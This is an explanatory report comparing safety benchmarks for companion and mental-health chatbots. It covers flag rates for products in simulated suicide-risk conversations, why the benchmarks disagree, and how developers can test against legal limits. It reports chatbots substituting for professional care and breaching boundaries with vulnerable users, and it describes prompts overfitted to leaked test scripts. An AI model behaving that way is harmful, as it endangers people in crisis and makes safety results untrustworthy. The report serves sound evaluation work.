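Most of these benchmarks test models without the hidden prompts, memory and filters of a finished product. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) instead used MIRROR-Eval to test the public versions of six products. They simulated six users in Singapore, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, who were either thinking about suicide or planning it. Each of the 960 conversations lasted 20 turns, and GPT-5.4 flagged nine kinds of harmful behaviour in the replies.

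| Product | Conversations with at least five harmful flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best friend character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of its conversations but still did badly, so it would have passed a test that only measured whether a model notices a risk. The therapist character had the highest rate, and its name alone would be a legal problem in several states.

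The flag closest to a therapy law is "substituting professional care". The companion apps averaged 2.02 of these flags per conversation when the user was thinking about suicide and 5.77 when the user was planning it. This was also the most disputed behaviour, with only four of the six expert reviewers agreeing with its definition. Unlike the clinicians in VERA-MH, who checked their judge's labels, these experts did not check GPT-5.4's, so the exact rates are uncertain. Judge error is still unlikely to explain the whole gap between 92.5% and 10%.

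### Why the results conflict

K-Bench's average score for autonomy and boundaries was 99.38 out of 100, while Cheng and colleagues found breaches in about 88% of conversations. Both results can be right because the tests differ in almost every respect.

| Study | What the simulated user does | How the study scores failures | When the conversation ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels and colleagues | Reveals problems gradually | Average of rubric items for the transcript | At 20 turns at most |
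| Cheng and colleagues | Pushes towards a breach | Any single breach counts | At the first breach or turn 20 |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Tries to elicit a safety failure | Each reply scored from 1 to 10 | At a failure or turn 10 |
| Liao and colleagues | Thinks about or plans suicide | Harmful flags counted in every reply | At turn 20 |

Model age explains part of the difference, since Cheng and colleagues tested three older models. It cannot explain all of it, because Gemini 2.5 Flash was in both studies. That model breached in 86% to 88% of conversations with Cheng and colleagues' patients, yet no configuration in K-Bench scored below 90.31 on boundaries.

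The scoring method probably matters more. If a model wrote one bad reply in every 20-turn conversation, 95% of its replies would be fine, but every conversation would contain a failure. K-Bench's judge scores the boundary items once for the whole transcript, so one bad reply among 19 good ones can have little or no effect on the score. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score in K-Bench, 98.96, but at least one harmful flag in 48.3% of its conversations in MIRROR-Eval. The two tests also differed in their users and criteria, so scoring is not the only cause of the gap.

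The criteria also differ in content. About half of the breaches Cheng and colleagues found were promises of certainty, which K-Bench may not count as a boundary problem at all. Pressure matters too, because a patient who keeps asking for such a promise is more likely to get one than a patient who never asks.

Stopping a conversation at the first breach removes every later reply in which the model might have corrected itself, and K-Bench's scores include those replies. The share of conversations that contain a breach stays the same.

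A developer testing whether a chatbot crosses a legal line should count the conversations with any crossing, as Cheng and colleagues do for breaches, because one crossing can be a violation. The simulated users should mostly behave like K-Bench's, because the law will apply mainly to people who aren't trying to make the model fail.

### Leaked tests and changed models

Vowels and colleagues keep K-Bench's patient prompts, transcripts and detailed scoring instructions private because a test loses its value once a model has learned the answers. As a result, outsiders cannot check which of the 47 items reward something that Illinois forbids. Bentley and colleagues publish all of VERA-MH, so anyone can inspect it or train a model on it.

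Test scripts can also leak within a company. An engineer who rewrites the system prompt until the model passes all 300 scripts has fitted the prompt to those scripts, even without any training. The developer could withhold 100 of them from the engineers, use those only for release decisions, and replace them after a few releases. If the model does much better on the 200 scripts the engineers can see than on the withheld ones, the results on the 200 are no longer reliable.

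Any change to the model, the prompt, the reasoning setting or the classifiers calls for a new test, because the effects can be hard to predict. In K-Bench, the same therapeutic prompt that helped the IBM model lowered one Nvidia model's score by 6.09 points. A newer model can also be worse at holding a professional boundary because its developer wants it to be more helpful. Escher and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 gave far more legal advice than the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Between the two releases, Anthropic had dropped a published principle that its models should suggest asking a lawyer.

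Small regressions are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the crossing rate from 2% to 5%, the developer needs about 590 conversations with each version, almost twice the 300 in this plan. Using the same scripts for both versions reduces the number somewhat.

Tests before release also miss anything real users do that the test scripts don't cover. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) draws on 352,649 conversations with a coaching tool for therapy clients and argues that clinicians cannot review every reply at that scale. If reviewers checking flagged and sampled replies find the chatbot crossing the legal line in a new way, a new test script should cover it.

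When a law changes, the developer should first rescore the saved replies under the new rule. If Utah adopted the Illinois ban, every treatment plan in the saved Utah conversations would become a crossing, even though the model's replies were the same. The developer should then add the new rule to the prompt and rerun the Utah scripts. The difference between the two scores shows how well the model follows the new rule. The developer should also rerun a sample of scripts from the other three states, where nothing should have changed.
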